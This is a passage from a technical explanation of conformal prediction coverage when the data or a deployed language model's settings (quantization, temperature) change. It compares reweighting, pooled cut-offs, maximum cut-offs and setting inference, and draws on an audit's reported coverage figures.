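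Reweighting the old calibration set is enough if only the class frequencies have changed. If the digits themselves look different, the old examples represent the new data poorly, and the model may need new training data. Both tests require true labels, so they can't monitor a system after deployment if those labels never become available.

### When the model changes instead of the data

Weighting old examples by their inputs cannot help if the questions stay the same but the model's settings change, because the density ratio is then 1 everywhere. This happened in the October 2026 audit by Doula and Mühlhäuser, where coverage on MMLU-Pro fell far below its 90% target.

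Doula and Mühlhäuser found smaller losses of coverage on their other three datasets, but these were hard to predict. With 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5 in deployment, average coverage fell from 91.2% to 82.7% on common-sense questions and from 90.1% to 86.3% on a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Coverage for individual models on the sorting task ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%. The worst choice of calibration setting left one model with 22% coverage on that task, averaged over the deployment temperatures.

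Pooling calibration examples from all 12 settings did not restore coverage. On MMLU-Pro it gave 68.6% coverage, because a pooled cut-off is right on average across the settings but can be far too low for one of them. Using the largest of the 12 separate cut-offs restored coverage in nearly every test. This method requires running labelled examples under every setting that might be used, and it assumes that the questions do not change.

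Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the current setting from the model's probabilities, so that they could use only the cut-offs for plausible settings. This method divides the allowed 10% error equally between identifying the setting and predicting the label. It also restored coverage in nearly every test, but its sets could be even larger than those from the largest cut-off.

If correct answers arrive after each prediction, the feedback methods also apply here, since they require no assumption about why the forecasts became wrong. Halving the temperature doubles every difference between logits, and the protected classification correction with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$ reverses this exactly by halving the log-odds.
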